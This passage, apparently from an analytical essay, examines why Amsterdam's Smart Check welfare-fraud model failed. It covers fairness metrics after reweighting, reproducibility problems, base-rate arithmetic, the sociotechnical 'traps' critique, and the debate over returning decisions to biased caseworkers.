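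The city's results are also not fully reproducible. When officials reran the analysis for the journalists, they could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and the figures for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding could explain. Lighthouse Reports considers the results substantively the same, so the overall pattern probably holds, but the discrepancies are a reason not to rely on small differences.

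### Does closing one gap always widen another?

After reweighting, the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. Lighthouse Reports compares this to whack-a-mole and says that, when base rates differ, reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. The impossibility theorems do not prove that claim, and in the loan example better data narrowed several gaps at once.

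The first model's own figures provide another counterexample. Suppose the city had investigated a random half of the people it flagged. Three of the four gaps would have halved, and the fourth would have stayed the same. A more accurate model could have narrowed all four. Take 100 people from each group, of whom 60 non-Dutch and 47 Dutch applicants warrant investigation. The better model correctly flags 45 and 36 of them, and wrongly flags 5 and 4 others:

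| Gap between groups, in percentage points | First model | Random half of its flags | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| Share of group wrongly flagged | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 6.3 | 6.3 | 0.0 |

Investigating a random half would also have missed more of the applications with real problems, so it is not a good policy. Amsterdam's trade-off resulted from this particular correction to this particular model. So did the model's reduced fairness to parents, since correcting for nationality does not mathematically have to make the model less fair to them.

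### Abstraction traps or technical errors

Sampling bias can explain the increase in investigations without an abstraction trap. The city applied a threshold to scores from an unrepresentative sample, a problem statisticians know how to correct. It could also have learned more about ordinary applications by investigating some at random. Meuwese and colleagues report that an expert committee recommended random checks, alongside other selection methods, for a similar system in Rotterdam.

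The framing trap applies only partly to Amsterdam's model because the city, unlike many developers, measured the human process that the model would replace and trained staff not to trust the scores too much. But accounts differ on the role people played in the pilot. Pulitzer Center says a human also reviewed each application, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the finding that the model was no better than caseworkers is based on a comparison with their earlier work on other applications.

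The reversal probably came from a change in the mix of applications or in how staff judged them. It is not a clear case of the portability trap, because the office, the law and the purpose stayed the same. The critique does help explain why the city put so much trust in equal results on old data. One manager said the project could continue "because it was fair", and Selbst and colleagues expect people to see a system as fair once it satisfies a formula.

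The formalism and solutionism traps fit the political dispute better than the statistical failure. The city presented its plans to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included benefit recipients and advocates. The city dropped age and several other variables in response to the Council's feedback, but in March 2022 the Council called for an end to the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. The Council also argued that the algorithm was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Suppose 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, and a model catches 24 of them and wrongly flags a tenth of the rest. Then 97 of its 121 flags are wrong, even if they are spread evenly across groups. Some of those 97 applications might contain honest mistakes worth correcting, but the Council's objection about proportionality is strong, and equalising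 false positives doesn't address it.

Other critics questioned the purpose. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. A city councillor asked whether the money could have paid for more personal contact with residents. Meuwese and colleagues write that the city never made clear why it chose machine learning over simpler rules that would have been easier to explain. These objections would have applied equally if the pilot had succeeded, so its failure is not evidence for them.

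One failed pilot does not show that debiasing generally fails in use. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, reports that independent evaluations of deployed public systems are rare, so there are few similar cases to compare the pilot with.

### Back to the caseworkers

People drew different conclusions from the failure. In October 2023, weeks before the pilot ended, the city's executive had written in a reply to the local court of audit that banning algorithms was undesirable and unnecessary, and that well-designed algorithms could be more objective than staff (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, 2023). By 2025 Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said the city would no longer use AI to evaluate applicants. Amnesty International goes further and wants a ban on risk profiling by governments everywhere (van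 Trigt, *Amnesty International*, 2026).

But stopping the pilot returned the decision to caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objects that the concerns about layered biases in the model apply to caseworkers as well. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agrees that the old process discriminates and says the Council had always said so. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.
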